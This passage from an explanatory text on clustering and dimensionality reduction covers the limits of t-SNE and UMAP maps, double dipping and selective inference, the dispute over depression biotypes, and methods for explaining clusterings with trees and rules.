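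A different program might handle constants and outliers better, but any flat map has limited room. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) ask how many dimensions a map needs to show which data points are neighbours. They describe the data only as a list of neighbouring pairs. The map must place the two points in each listed pair within a set distance of each other and keep all other pairs at least that far apart.

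For almost every possible list, an ordinary map with straight-line distances needs a dimension of at least n/15 − 1/4, or about 176 for n = 2,638 cells. Snoeck and colleagues measure dimension by how many half-size balls it takes to cover a full-size one. On that scale the plane has dimension 3, so a flat map is impossible for most lists.

"Most" here means most of all possible lists, counted equally, as if a coin toss decided whether any two cells were neighbours. In real data, each cell has comparatively few neighbours, and these tend to be neighbours of one another. Snoeck and colleagues also studied random lists with few neighbours per object and random lists with built-in groups. For these, the dimension usually still had to grow with the number of objects, but much more slowly.

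The requirement is also strict, because one misplaced pair counts as failure. If pairs that aren't neighbours only have to be half a radius apart, so that some may be closer than some neighbours, the proven minimum grows with the logarithm of n. By Snoeck and colleagues' formula, it passes 3 only above 67 million objects, so this version doesn't rule out a flat map for data sets of ordinary size. They leave open what fraction of neighbourhoods a flat map could preserve. They also point out that their theorems concern local neighbourhoods and so don't contradict the earlier proofs that t-SNE separates well-separated groups.

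### Are the maps worth drawing?

Biologists disagree about whether imperfect maps are useful. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data severely. They consider such maps "counter-productive" for exploring biology and compare making them to forcing cells into the shape of an elephant. They recommend choosing an embedding to suit a particular hypothesis instead of using one map for every purpose.

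Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agree that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances. They object that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures of quality. They think it is better to measure how many of a cell's neighbours are still its neighbours in the map, and whether cells of the same type stay together. By those measures, they find that the maps carry biological information.

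How accurate a map seems depends heavily on the measure used. Suppose a map of the 2,638 cells preserves 3 of each cell's 15 nearest neighbours. It has lost 80% of them, but it is still about 35 times better than chance, because a cell would keep fewer than 0.1 of its 15 neighbours on average if the dots were placed at random. If the 12 lost neighbours have been replaced by other cells of the same type, the map also separates the types perfectly. This map would satisfy a biologist who wants to check roughly where the B cells are, but it would mislead one who wants to trace how a particular cell develops into another.

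The reply by Lause and colleagues helps less than it might seem to in deciding whether groups are real, because measuring whether a map keeps types together requires already knowing the types. In the blood-cell tutorial, the type names were attached to groups that came from clustering the same cells, so agreement between the names and the islands would show only that two methods found similar patterns in the same table. The agreement would be more convincing if the names came from another source, such as purified cells like those of Zheng and colleagues.

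Kobak and Berens, who wrote the reply with one co-author, had themselves warned against careless maps in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (2019). They wrote that t-SNE is excellent for local structure but that simple applications often misrepresent the overall layout. They suggested starting from the principal components instead of random positions, moving the dots in larger steps, and combining several neighbourhood sizes. These measures can make the positions of the islands more meaningful, but they do not restore the information that t-SNE discards when it ignores a constant.

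### How people read maps

Irizarry's main example concerns human ancestry. A paper from All of Us, a large American health research programme, included a UMAP map of participants' genetic data in which the islands appeared to match racial and ethnic groups. Irizarry made a similar map with public data on five populations: British, Spanish, Yoruba from Nigeria, African American and Puerto Rican. Most African Americans fell in one distinct island and most Puerto Ricans in another, but a few people from each population fell in the other's island.

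Irizarry then plotted the first two principal components of the same data. The Europeans and the Yoruba were at opposite ends of the first component. The African Americans and Puerto Ricans were spread out between them, with no clear gap between the two groups, though African Americans were closer to the Yoruba on average. This fits what historians know about their ancestry, which mixes European and West African in proportions that vary from person to person. A plot of two components can hide a real gap in another direction, but here the history supports it. Irizarry could also look up how much each genetic variant contributed to the first component, which UMAP does not report. He still thinks UMAP is useful for exploration. On images of handwritten digits, it tends to produce ten separate clusters, one for each digit.

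Misreadings like this seem to be common. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. They concluded from earlier experiments that these methods are suitable for finding clusters, outliers and an object's neighbours, but not for judging the distances between objects or between clusters, the density of a cluster, or how far apart labelled classes are. They found that researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP for the unsuitable tasks anyway, and that 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the 12 practitioners the team interviewed used UMAP partly because they expected reviewers to criticise anything else.

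Jeon and colleagues judged each paper by its method alone, because hardly any reported the settings, so some of the uses they counted as mistakes may have been harmless. They also counted about half of the uses of principal components and a related method as misuse, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to t-SNE and UMAP. The papers they reviewed aren't typical of science as a whole. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that principal components were used much more widely than t-SNE or UMAP. But it also found that researchers often use maps to confirm a hypothesis as well as to look for one, and warned that this can lead to spurious conclusions.

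### What a map can support

Proofs show that t-SNE separates groups that are far enough apart, so if a carefully made map shows no separate clusters, the data probably do not contain compact groups with wide gaps between them. The data may still contain elongated or overlapping groups, and a few objects lying between groups can keep them from appearing separate on the map.

An island in the map is a reason to look for a group. Its members probably resemble one another more than they resemble most other objects, but scientists need the original distances to judge how distinct they are. A silhouette score calculated from those distances would easily distinguish the blood cells from their look-alike. The number of islands is also an uncertain guide to the number of groups. *All the single cells* recommends UMAP mainly for a rough idea of how many cell types there are, but the single cloud that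 Irizarry tested appeared as several islands. Repeating the map with other starting positions and settings can reveal some false islands, though an island that appears every time may still be a slight difference that the method has enlarged.

The size of an island, its density and its distance from other islands are poor evidence about the data, and so are apparent outliers. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers because people in a user study did better with these methods than with principal components, whereas t-SNE did worse in the fraud example. An isolated dot is worth investigating, but an analyst who sees no isolated dots can't conclude that the data has no outliers.

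Colouring the dots by a label that the program never used, such as the patient or the day of the measurement, is often more informative than the shape of the islands. If dots with two different labels are thoroughly mixed, the objects they represent are probably similar in the original data too. The choice of map affects how mixed the dots look, so *scArchon*, a comparison of programs that predict how cells respond to a treatment, shows predicted and real cells in three kinds of map. If an island consists almost entirely of cells measured on one day, researchers should first check whether something went wrong in the laboratory that day. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises researchers to confirm by experiment anything they discover with UMAP.

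## How can scientists test whether a group exists at all?

A biologist who sees an island on a map, or a compact cluster in the original distances, will usually want to test whether its members differ from the other cells. The kind of test that medical researchers use to compare treated patients with untreated ones is valid only if the groups were formed before anyone looked at the measurements. If a clustering program formed them from the same measurements, the test will find a difference almost every time, even when there are no real groups.

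Suppose a computer draws 100 values from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An analyst splits them at their mean and compares the halves. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, so the means differ by 1.6. Each half has a standard deviation of only about 0.6, because it covers half the range. The t statistic divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

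t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

If the analyst had chosen the two groups of 50 beforehand, chance alone would give a t beyond 2 (in either direction) about one time in 20, and a t of 13 less than once in 10²⁰. Yet all the values came from a single distribution. Collecting more data makes the test more misleading, because t grows with the square root of the sample size and would be about 132 with 10,000 values.

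Using the same data to form groups and then to test whether they differ is called double dipping. It is routine in single-cell biology, where analysts cluster the cells and then test each gene for a difference between the clusters. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) gives a function in Seurat as one example. The paper also reports a test on 600 memory T cells from Zheng and colleagues' purified blood cells, which, as far as anyone knows, contain no separate types. Hierarchical clustering divided the 600 cells into three groups, and a classical test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups had the same true mean.

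### Splitting the objects, or splitting the counts

Gao and colleagues show that splitting the data does not solve the problem. Suppose the analyst clusters half of the objects, uses the result to assign the other half to groups, and runs the test on the second half only. In the example, the first 50 values would put the boundary near 0. The analyst would then sort the other 50 by which side of 0 they fall on, and the two sides would again differ by about 1.6. The t statistic would drop from 13 to about 9, only because there are half as many values. The test fails because the analyst still used the second half's values to decide which group each object belongs to, even though those values played no part in placing the boundary.

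Statisticians can avoid finding false differences between groups by using data thinning, which splits each measurement instead of the set of objects. Suppose a gene is equally active in every cell and yields 8 molecules per cell on average. The counts differ only by chance and follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The analyst tosses a coin for each molecule to assign it to one of two tables. Every cell now has two counts that average 4, and for Poisson counts these two are independent. The analyst clusters the cells with the first table and tests the groups with the second. A cell that landed in the high group by chance is no more likely than any other to have a high count in the second table, so the false difference disappears. However, each table has only half the molecules, which makes rare or subtle cell types harder to find.

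The two counts of a cell are independent only if the original counts follow a Poisson distribution, and real counts usually vary more than that. If the variance is 16 instead of 8, the two counts have a correlation of 1/3. Splitting 100 cells into halves by their first count then gives a t-statistic of about 2.8 for the second count, which looks significant. Whether this is a false alarm depends on where the extra variation comes from. If the gene really is more active in some cells than in others, the two halves do differ on average. But the activity may vary smoothly from cell to cell, with no gap separating two groups.

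### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues keep all the data in one table and change the test. Their p-value compares the observed difference only with differences from data in which the clustering would have returned the same two groups:

p = P(D ≥ d, given that the clustering returns these groups)

Here d is the observed distance between the two group means, and D is the distance that chance would produce if the true means were equal. This method is called selective inference because it accounts for the analyst having selected the groups to test by looking at the data.

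To calculate the probability, they imagine sliding the two groups closer together or further apart, with everything else unchanged, and work out at which distances the clustering would still return the same groups. In the example of 100 values, d is 1.6. The two values nearest the boundary are very close together, so the groups can slide only a little before a value crosses the mean and changes sides. Suppose this happens when the distance has shrunk to 1.575. If the noise has a known standard deviation of 1, D is the size of a normal variable with a standard deviation of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The classical p-value is the chance that D is at least 1.6, about 10⁻¹⁵. The selective p-value is this chance divided by the chance that D is at least 1.575, which is nearly as small. The result is about 0.37, so the difference is unremarkable for groups formed in this way.

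Two real groups, such as 50 values around 0 and 50 around 10, have a wide gap between them. The distance between their centers could shrink from 10 to about 4.5 before any value changed groups, and the selective p-value would be practically zero.

The corrected test worked well on the blood cells. For the three groups of memory T cells, it gave p-values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70 instead of values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. When Gao and colleagues mixed 200 memory T cells with 200 B cells and 200 monocytes, the clustering recovered the three types almost exactly, and every p-value was below 10⁻²⁷.

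The test can also miss obvious groups. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 female penguins by the lengths of their bills and flippers. The test correctly found no difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, against 0.004 for the classical test). But it detected a difference in only two of the five pairs of clusters that contained different species. The other three pairs had p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71, although the clusters look far apart in a plot. In those three cases, moving the groups slightly closer together would have changed the clustering, so the test could not distinguish them from an arbitrary division of the data. The calculation also holds more of the data fixed than necessary, which further reduces the test's power. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) reports substantially more powerful tests from a version of hierarchical clustering that adds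 randomness to the merging of groups.

Another weakness is that the basic test assumes normally distributed noise of a known size. Gao and colleagues write that the size is unlikely to be known in practice, so they estimate it. They prove that, in large samples, an estimate that is too high does not raise the rate of false alarms. An estimate that is too low can raise it. If the analyst in the example had estimated the noise from within the two halves, where the standard deviation is 0.6, this would have reintroduced double dipping and lowered the p-value from 0.37 to about 0.06.

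Other statisticians have adapted the approach to k-means and to single features. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) gives a test biologists could apply to one gene at a time, again assuming normal noise. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) tests the null hypothesis that a given feature does not truly separate two clusters, which is closer to what biologists want to know when they look for marker genes.

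All these tests, however, compare averages, which can differ even when there are no separate groups. In Gao and colleagues' model, every object has its own true values, and the null hypothesis is that the average of these values is the same in both clusters. If depression varies smoothly from mild to severe and a program splits the patients in the middle, the true averages of the two halves differ, and a good test should detect the difference. That result would be correct, but it would not show that there are two kinds of depression.

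### Comparing with data that have no groups

To test for groups more directly, an analyst can simulate data that have none. The analyst chooses a score for how well the data divide, such as the silhouette score, and calculates it for the real clustering. The analyst then draws many artificial data sets of the same size from a single cloud with the same variances and correlations, and clusters each in the same way. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that score at least as well as the real one. In the example, the analyst would compare the t of 13 with the t statistics of other normal samples split at their means. Those are also about 13, so the difference would no longer count as evidence of two groups.

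*Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* points out that the null hypothesis of this kind of test is that the data contain no clusters at all, whereas selective inference compares two particular clusters. If an algorithm finds ten groups, a low p-value from this kind of test therefore doesn't show which of them are real.

The result also depends on what the analyst means by "no groups". This usually means a single normal distribution, but data can depart from one in many ways without forming groups. If the 100 values were spread evenly between two limits, splitting them in the middle would give a t of about 17. Samples of 100 from a normal distribution rarely give a t above 16. The test would correctly reject a single normal distribution, but a careless reader would conclude that there are two groups.

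Gene counts are far from normally distributed, so biologists have built tests with more realistic comparisons. Grabski, Street and Irizarry fit a statistical model of a single cell population to the cells around each split in a hierarchical tree. They keep the split only if it separates the real cells better than it would separate cells simulated from the model. The program ClusterDE simulates one population that resembles the real cells, runs the same clustering and gene tests on it, and uses the results as a baseline for judging marker genes. Another program, CHOIR, trains a classifier to tell two neighbouring clusters apart and merges them if the classifier does little better than one trained on shuffled labels. The first two methods depend on how well they model a single population. If real cells of one type vary in a way the model omits, such as by stage of cell division, the extra variation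 may look like another type.

### Repeating the clustering

Other checks do not require a model of the data. The simplest is resampling stability, in which the analyst clusters many random subsets of the objects and sees which groups recur, as Chang and colleagues did with the stars. This is a good way to discard groups, because a group that disappears when a few objects are missing is a poor basis for a discovery.

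Surviving the check is weaker evidence than failing it. If the analyst draws a new sample of 100 from the 100 values, allowing repeats, the mean moves by about 0.08 on average. Only about 3% of the values switch groups, so the two groups survive the check even though they are false.

A stricter version requires the grouping to carry over to objects that were not used to form it. He and Allen call this generalisability and trace it to two earlier groups of statisticians, who used it to choose the number of clusters. The analyst divides the objects into two separate sets and clusters each separately. A classifier learns the groups from the first set and predicts a group for every object in the second. The adjusted Rand index, or a similar measure, then shows how well the predictions match the groups found in the second set. This avoids a problem with ordinary resampling, which compares overlapping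 subsets that agree partly because they share objects. He and Allen also use generalisability to score the importance of features.

Even so, the false groups in the example generalise quite well. The means of two separate sets of 50 values differ by about 0.16 on average, so a boundary learned from one set classifies about 94% of the other correctly, and the adjusted Rand index is nearly 0.8. This happens because a line of values has only one obvious place to cut, as does the cigar-shaped cloud that k-means always cuts across the middle. In a round cloud with many features, the program would probably cut the two sets in different directions, and the predictions would fail.

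He and Allen also mention some practical drawbacks. Each set contains fewer objects, the result can depend on how the analyst happened to divide them, and small groups are affected most. A cell type that makes up 0.5% of the 2,638 blood cells in the tutorial would have about 13 members, leaving six or seven in each half. A clustering program could easily miss it in one of the halves.

### Four subtypes of depression?

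A doctor can diagnose depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the same diagnosis may have little in common. Psychiatrists have long suspected that the diagnosis covers several illnesses. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) reported finding four, which they called biotypes.

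Drysdale and colleagues worked with functional connectivity, meaning how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together while a person lies in a scanner. With 258 regions there are about 33,000 pairs, and each pair is a feature. They clustered 220 patients from two sites, all of whom were depressed at the time and had not improved on at least two antidepressants. Before clustering, they kept only the features that correlated most with the patients' symptoms, fewer than 200 in all. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find a weighted sum of brain features and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlated as strongly as possible. This produced two such pairs of sums, one related to loss of pleasure and the other to anxiety, with correlations above 0.9. Hierarchical clustering on the two brain sums gave four groups, each with between 20% and 34% of the patients.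 They chose four because that number gave the highest ratio of variance between groups to variance within them, while leaving enough patients in each group.

Several checks seemed to support the biotypes. When 50 patients had a second scan four to six weeks later, 90% fell in the same biotype. Programs trained to tell patients of each biotype from healthy people correctly classified 86% of 477 new people. The biotypes also predicted who would benefit from magnetic stimulation of the brain. Among the 124 patients who received it, 82.5% of those in the first biotype and 61% of those in the third improved, compared with only 25% in the second and about 30% in the fourth.

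None of these results shows that there are four groups, or any groups, because all of them could occur if patients varied continuously. The repeat scan tested stability, and a patient's position on a continuum can be stable. The programs tested on new people had to tell patients from healthy volunteers, which doesn't require groups among the patients. Response to treatment could differ between arbitrary slices of a continuum.

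Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, applied the same procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both, and added tests they thought the original study lacked. They selected 150 of about 37,700 brain features and obtained canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.97, even higher than in the original study. To test whether correlations this high could arise by chance, they shuffled the symptoms among the patients 1,999 times, which breaks any real link between brain and symptoms, and repeated the whole procedure each time, including feature selection. In 64% of the shuffled data sets, the first correlation was at least as high as in the real data.

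Shuffled data can give a correlation of 0.99 because the analysis fits so many features to so few patients. A weighted sum of 150 random features, fitted to 187 patients, explains about 150/186, or 81%, of the variation in any one symptom. The analysis also chooses the best weights for the 17 symptoms, which raises the expected correlation for random numbers to about 0.99. A conventional test gave a p-value below 0.0001 because it did not account for how Dinga and colleagues had selected the features. When they fitted the weights to nine tenths of the patients and applied them to the rest, the average correlations were 0.07 and −0.07.

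They then tested the clusters and found that the best division had three groups, with a silhouette score of 0.34. They also simulated samples of 187 from a single two-dimensional normal cloud and clustered them the same way, and 19% scored at least as high. For the variance ratio, which Drysdale and colleagues had used to choose four groups, the figure was 45%. The groups weren't stable either. Leaving out a single patient and repeating the procedure from the start moved many of the others to different places in the cloud. Drysdale and colleagues had also checked stability by resampling, but only after selecting the features and fitting the weights, so they didn't test the steps most likely to be unstable.

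Dinga and colleagues didn't prove the original biotypes false, because their patients and methods differed from those of the original study. Judging by the depression questionnaire, 30% of their patients were not depressed at the time of the scan, and some had only ever had an anxiety disorder. They also used a different questionnaire and cleaned the scans differently. In the original study, Drysdale and colleagues had assigned 92 further patients to biotypes by their brain scans alone, and each biotype had a similar symptom profile to before. Dinga and colleagues concede that this result points to a real link between brain and symptoms, but they dispute that such a link shows that patients fall into groups. Nobody had tested whether the original data could have come from a single cloud, and they thought the published plot looked more like one.

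They also doubt that groups would be useful to doctors. Under the four-biotype scheme, a slight change in the scan of a patient near a boundary could make the predicted chance of improvement fall from 80% to 20%. A prediction based on the patient's position in the cloud would change only slightly and would use more of the information in the scan.

After Dinga and colleagues released an early version of their paper, members of the original team replied in Grosenick, Shi and colleagues (2018), *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression*. They acknowledged that they had not tested the stability of the canonical correlations extensively, and that the method fits noise when there are many features. When they reanalysed the data from the 220 patients, they found that 14 of 16 symptoms correlated with more brain features than chance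 would explain. In a second sample of 184 patients, chosen to resemble the Dutch sample and with data processed in a similar way, this was true of 10 symptoms, and the effects were small. They concluded that mixed diagnoses and different data processing could have kept Dinga and colleagues from detecting the link between symptoms and brain features. They also reported that the analysis predicts much better in patients left out of the fitting when it penalises large weights.

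The reply makes a fair case that brain connectivity and symptoms are related, at least in patients with severe, current depression. But Dinga and colleagues had already partly granted this. We would expect such a relation even if patients differed only by degree, so it doesn't help decide whether there are four groups or none.

Later studies disagree on the number of depression subtypes. *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach* (Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2018) found three, using data from 67 patients and 67 healthy people. A much larger study of 1,148 patients and 1,079 healthy people found two, according to the trade publication HMP Global Learning Network. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes*, a review, cites studies that found two, three and four subtypes, and notes that a later, far larger study contradicted Drysdale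 and colleagues on how subtypes relate to symptoms. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reports three subtypes in each of two data sets, using an algorithm that sets the number itself. Finding the same number twice is stronger evidence than a single result, but two data sets of similar shape could also produce it even if neither contains distinct groups.

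The disagreement could come from differences in patients, scanners and methods, as Grosenick and colleagues would probably argue. One would also expect it if patients vary continuously and each method divides them differently. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* avoids the problem of picking the best of tens of thousands of brain measures by starting from a small number chosen on theoretical grounds. Its biotypes responded differently to drugs and to behavioural treatment. For example, one benefited more than the others from behavioural treatment. If this holds up in new patients, it could be useful to doctors whether or not there are gaps between the biotypes.

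### Real differences with the wrong cause

A group that is stable, generalises to new objects, and stands out from any reasonable single cloud may still be an artefact of measurement. The crowded droplets in Zheng and colleagues' blood sample would probably pass all these tests, because they formed a real pattern and statistical tests protect only against mistaking chance for a pattern.

Dinga and colleagues warn that clustering on biological data alone may group people by brain size, body type or ancestry, because these often vary more than anything related to the illness. A second scan a month later wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a person's brain size and ancestry stay the same. People who move their heads a lot in one scan may also do so in the next, and head movement changes the measured connectivity. Drysdale and colleagues therefore checked whether their biotypes differed in head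 movement, age or medication, and found no significant differences. They also limited the clustering to two sites with nearly identical scanning procedures. These checks are better evidence against an artefact than the 90% agreement between scans, but they cover only the causes that someone thought of and recorded. Data processing can also create a pattern, as it did in a study of microbes in tumours that its journal later retracted.

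Correcting for a suspected artefact by calculation can also remove real differences between patients. Dinga and colleagues subtracted the average differences between their four study sites so that the clusters would not simply reflect the scanners. But the 36 patients at one site had milder depression than the rest, so the subtraction also removed any real difference in connectivity associated with milder depression. Nobody can tell from those data alone how much of the difference between sites came from the scanner and how much from the illness. To separate them, researchers would have to scan some of the same patients at several sites, or recruit patients with a similar range of severity at each.

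## Which features produced a grouping?

Even if a group of patients passes every statistical test and every check on the scanner, a doctor will still want to know which measurements produced the grouping. The usual list of features that differ between the finished groups may not answer this, because He and Allen point out that those features may not be the ones that formed the groups.

A feature can differ strongly between groups without having helped to form them. K-means divided the five blood cells with CD3D counts of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 10 into {0, 1, 3} and {7, 10}. If the table also had a second column with the same counts, and the analyst left it out of the clustering, the group means would differ by about 7.2 in both columns. Any test would give both columns the same p-value, although the second had no influence on the groups. Real genes can come close to this. CD3D and CD3E, for example,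 code for different parts of the same receptor, so they tend to be active in the same cells. The blood-cell tutorial clusters on only 2,000 genes, so genes outside those 2,000 can also differ between the groups in this way.

A test of means can also miss features that produced the grouping. For example, a density-based method uses both coordinates to separate a round cloud of points from the ring around it. But the cloud and the ring have the same centre, so each coordinate has the same mean in both groups.

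For k-means, arithmetic shows why a particular object is in its group. In an example with six cells and counts for two genes, the cells (0,0), (3,0) and (0,3) form one group, with its centre at (1,1), and (5,5), (2,5) and (5,2) form the other, with its centre at (4,4). The squared distance from the cell (3,0) to its own centre is 4 + 1 = 5, and to the other centre it is 1 + 16 = 17. The first gene therefore adds 3 more to the squared distance from the cell's own centre than to that from the other centre, while the second gene adds 15 less.

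Louvain doesn't compute such a sum, because it works from links between neighbours. A neural network's embedding does allow one, but the terms don't correspond to named features. Researchers who use these methods can replace the clustering with rules that a person can read, or keep it and probe it from outside.

### Replacing a clustering with a tree

A decision tree sorts objects by asking whether one feature is above or below a threshold, then another, until each object reaches a group. Moshkovitz and colleagues proposed in 2020 to call a clustering explainable if such a tree describes it. Argov and Wagner (2025), in *SPEX*, explain their method, Iterative Mistake Minimization, which takes a finished k-means clustering and its centres and turns them into a tree:

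1. Consider every threshold on every feature that puts at least two centres on opposite sides.
2. For each one, count the mistakes, meaning the objects that land on the other side from their own centre.
3. Make the cut with the fewest mistakes.
4. Repeat within each part until it contains only one centre, ignoring objects that an earlier cut has already separated from theirs.

A tree for k groups needs k − 1 cuts, so it uses at most k − 1 features. A tree for nine groups of blood cells would use at most eight genes.

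In the example of six cells, no single cut reproduces the two groups, and the best cuts misplace one cell. If the tree splits on whether the first gene's count is at most 1, the cell (3,0) goes into the wrong group. The total squared distance to the group centres is 24 for the k-means groups and rises to 29.25 for the tree's groups, even with the centres recalculated. The ratio, about 1.22, is called the price of explainability.

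Three other cuts are exactly as good, and two of them use the second gene. The program has to choose among the tied cuts arbitrarily, so the tree uses only one gene, although k-means treated both alike. The tree puts the cell (3,0) in the wrong group because it leaves out the gene that kept the cell in its original group. A tree like this is a readable substitute for the clustering, and if a feature is missing from the tree, that is only weak evidence that the clustering did not use it.

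### How much worse can the tree be?

Moshkovitz and colleagues proved that when a small decision tree must define the k groups, the error grows by a factor whose limit depends only on k, not on the number of objects or features. The limit is a constant times k² for k-means, and a constant times k for k-medians, a related method that adds up plain distances instead of squared ones. The k-means limit is higher because squaring gives distant mistakes much more weight.

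Other mathematicians have since tightened these limits. Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Narayanan score each cut by dividing its number of mistakes by the number of centres on the side with fewer. This discourages cuts that split off one centre at a time, and it lowers the limit for k-means to the order of k log k. Methods that choose cuts partly at random do better still. For k-medians, the best limit is (1 + o(1)) ln k, where the o(1) term vanishes as k grows, and for some data no tree can do better. For k-means, the best limit is of the order of k ln ln k, and for some data no tree can do better than the order of k.

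These results differ a lot in practice. With 100 groups, ln k is only 4.6, so the total distance from objects to their centres in a k-medians tree is at most a few times that in the original clustering. For a k-means tree, the total squared distance can be on the order of a hundred times the original in the worst case. These results limit only the totals, so a tree with a low total can still put many objects in different groups from the original if those objects lie between two centres.

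### Trees without centres, and trees from the start

Iterative Mistake Minimization needs centres, so it can't explain groups produced by a method such as Louvain. An analyst can instead train an ordinary classification tree to predict each object's group. According to Argov and Wagner, the usual training method rewards cuts that separate objects from different groups but doesn't reward keeping members of the same group together. The tree may therefore cut through two groups even when a clean cut between groups is available.

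Their own method, SpEx, links every pair of objects in the same group and looks for cuts that break few links. For a set of objects S, it calculates

ψ(S) = (links that the cut breaks) / (sum of the number of links of each object in S)

and it chooses the threshold that minimises the total of ψ for the two sides. In the example of six cells, each group has three links and every cell has two. Cutting the first gene just above 1 breaks two links, which gives 2/4 + 2/8 = 0.75. Cutting it just above 2 breaks four links, which gives 4/6 + 4/6 ≈ 1.33, so SpEx avoids that cut.

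The method rests on a theorem about when a good cut must exist. Some threshold on some feature always has a total of at most

√(mean squared distance between linked objects / mean squared distance between any two objects)

For the six cells this is √(12/17) ≈ 0.84, and the best cut is below it. The theorem guarantees a better cut when the members of a group are closer to one another compared with objects in general. But it covers only one cut at a time, and SpEx has no proven limit on how much worse the whole tree's grouping can be than the original.

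Argov and Wagner tested SpEx on clusterings from another method that also doesn't use centres. On three small tables with between 4 and 30 features, the SpEx trees matched the clusterings well, with adjusted Rand indices from 0.79 to 0.85. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each described by 512 numbers from a neural network, the index was only 0.28, and an ordinary classification tree scored 0.03. Nine thresholds on 512 features evidently couldn't reproduce those groups, so even the SpEx tree explains a different grouping from the one the analyst started with.

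Building the groups and the tree together avoids the mismatch. In *Interpretable Clustering via Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees*, Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2026) divide each numerical feature into two to six intervals and allow some adjacent intervals to merge. Every combination of intervals, such as "women under 20", is a candidate group. A program then selects the candidates that minimise the total squared distance from objects to their group centres, with no object in more than one group. Because each question in the tree can have more than two answers, the trees are often shallow. For 210 wheat kernels of three varieties, the method divided a single feature into three intervals, and the resulting groups had an adjusted Rand index of 0.61 with the varieties. Two rival methods, tuned in the same way, used trees three questions deep and reached 0.57 and 0.52.

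The rules now define the groups, so there is no mismatch. But a feature outside the tree may have influenced it, because the program uses squared distances over all features to choose the rules. The method also must list every candidate rule before choosing. Suzuki and colleagues' four data sets had at most 18 features. With 2,000 genes, each divided into only two intervals, there would be about 10.7 billion candidate rules with three conditions.

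### Describing the groups afterwards

To explain a clustering without changing it, analysts often train a surrogate model, here a classifier that predicts each object's group from its features. They then use Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to divide each prediction among the features. Features become known one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting change in the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

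Suppose the classifier can tell two equally large groups apart using either CD3D or the column that copies it. With neither column, it gives the right group a probability of 50%; with either or both, 100%. The first column added raises the probability by 50 points and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 25 points. The copy receives half the credit even though the analyst withheld it from the clustering. (If the classifier uses only one of the columns, some versions of the calculation give that column all the credit, and it may be the copy.) The values describe the surrogate, and their calculation uses no information about how the groups arose. Mathematicians have also proved more general limits on what attributions can reveal.

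A list of scores is also hard to turn into a description of a group. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek and Somech, 2025) describes a program that looks for short rules instead. One example uses census data on people's age, education, work and family. Of the 373 people in one group, 370 are between 16 and 48, score between 4 and 13 on an education scale, and are not husbands. Another 20 people fit this rule but belong to other groups, so it covers 99% of the group with an error of 5%. A shorter rule, which requires only an age from 16 to 35 and the same education range, covers fewer members but has an error of 4%. The program reports both rules because neither is better in every respect.

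To find such rules, Cluster-Explorer divides each numerical feature into overlapping intervals in several ways and adds negative conditions such as "not a husband". It then searches for combinations of up to five conditions that hold for at least 80% of a group. It discards any rule for which more than 30% of the matching objects belong to other groups.

Ofek and Somech compared Cluster-Explorer with four other programs on 98 clusterings of 19 data sets. They scored each rule by averaging its coverage, its accuracy (1 minus the error) and its brevity (1 divided by the number of conditions). Cluster-Explorer scored 0.84 and the next best program 0.72, while rules assembled from a surrogate's Shapley values scored 0.32. The score gives brevity as much weight as accuracy, so a one-condition rule that covers only 80% of a group and is wrong about 30% of the objects it matches scores 0.83, higher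 than the 0.76 for the three-condition rule for the 373 people. Cluster-Explorer also searches for the same qualities that the score measures, whereas Shapley values were not designed to produce short rules.

Twelve people with some experience of data analysis also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 without knowing which program had produced them. They gave Cluster-Explorer an average of 6.0 and the next best program 3.7. A fourth kind of explanation, which showed the object closest to the group's mean, got 1.7. Hu and colleagues list typical members among the standard ways to explain a cluster, but typical members can be hard to use when each object has many features. The ratings show which descriptions people like. Nobody asked the participants to work out which features the clustering had used, and they could not have learned this from the rules, because the search uses only the table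 and the finished groups.

*InfoClus* (Lai, Heiter and colleagues, 2025) helps people read maps made with t-SNE or UMAP. The program divides a map into groups and labels each with the few original features whose distribution in the group differs most from their distribution in the whole data set. These labels give a biologist somewhere to start, but a feature can have an unusual distribution in a group without having caused the points to be placed together.

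### What would move an object to another group?

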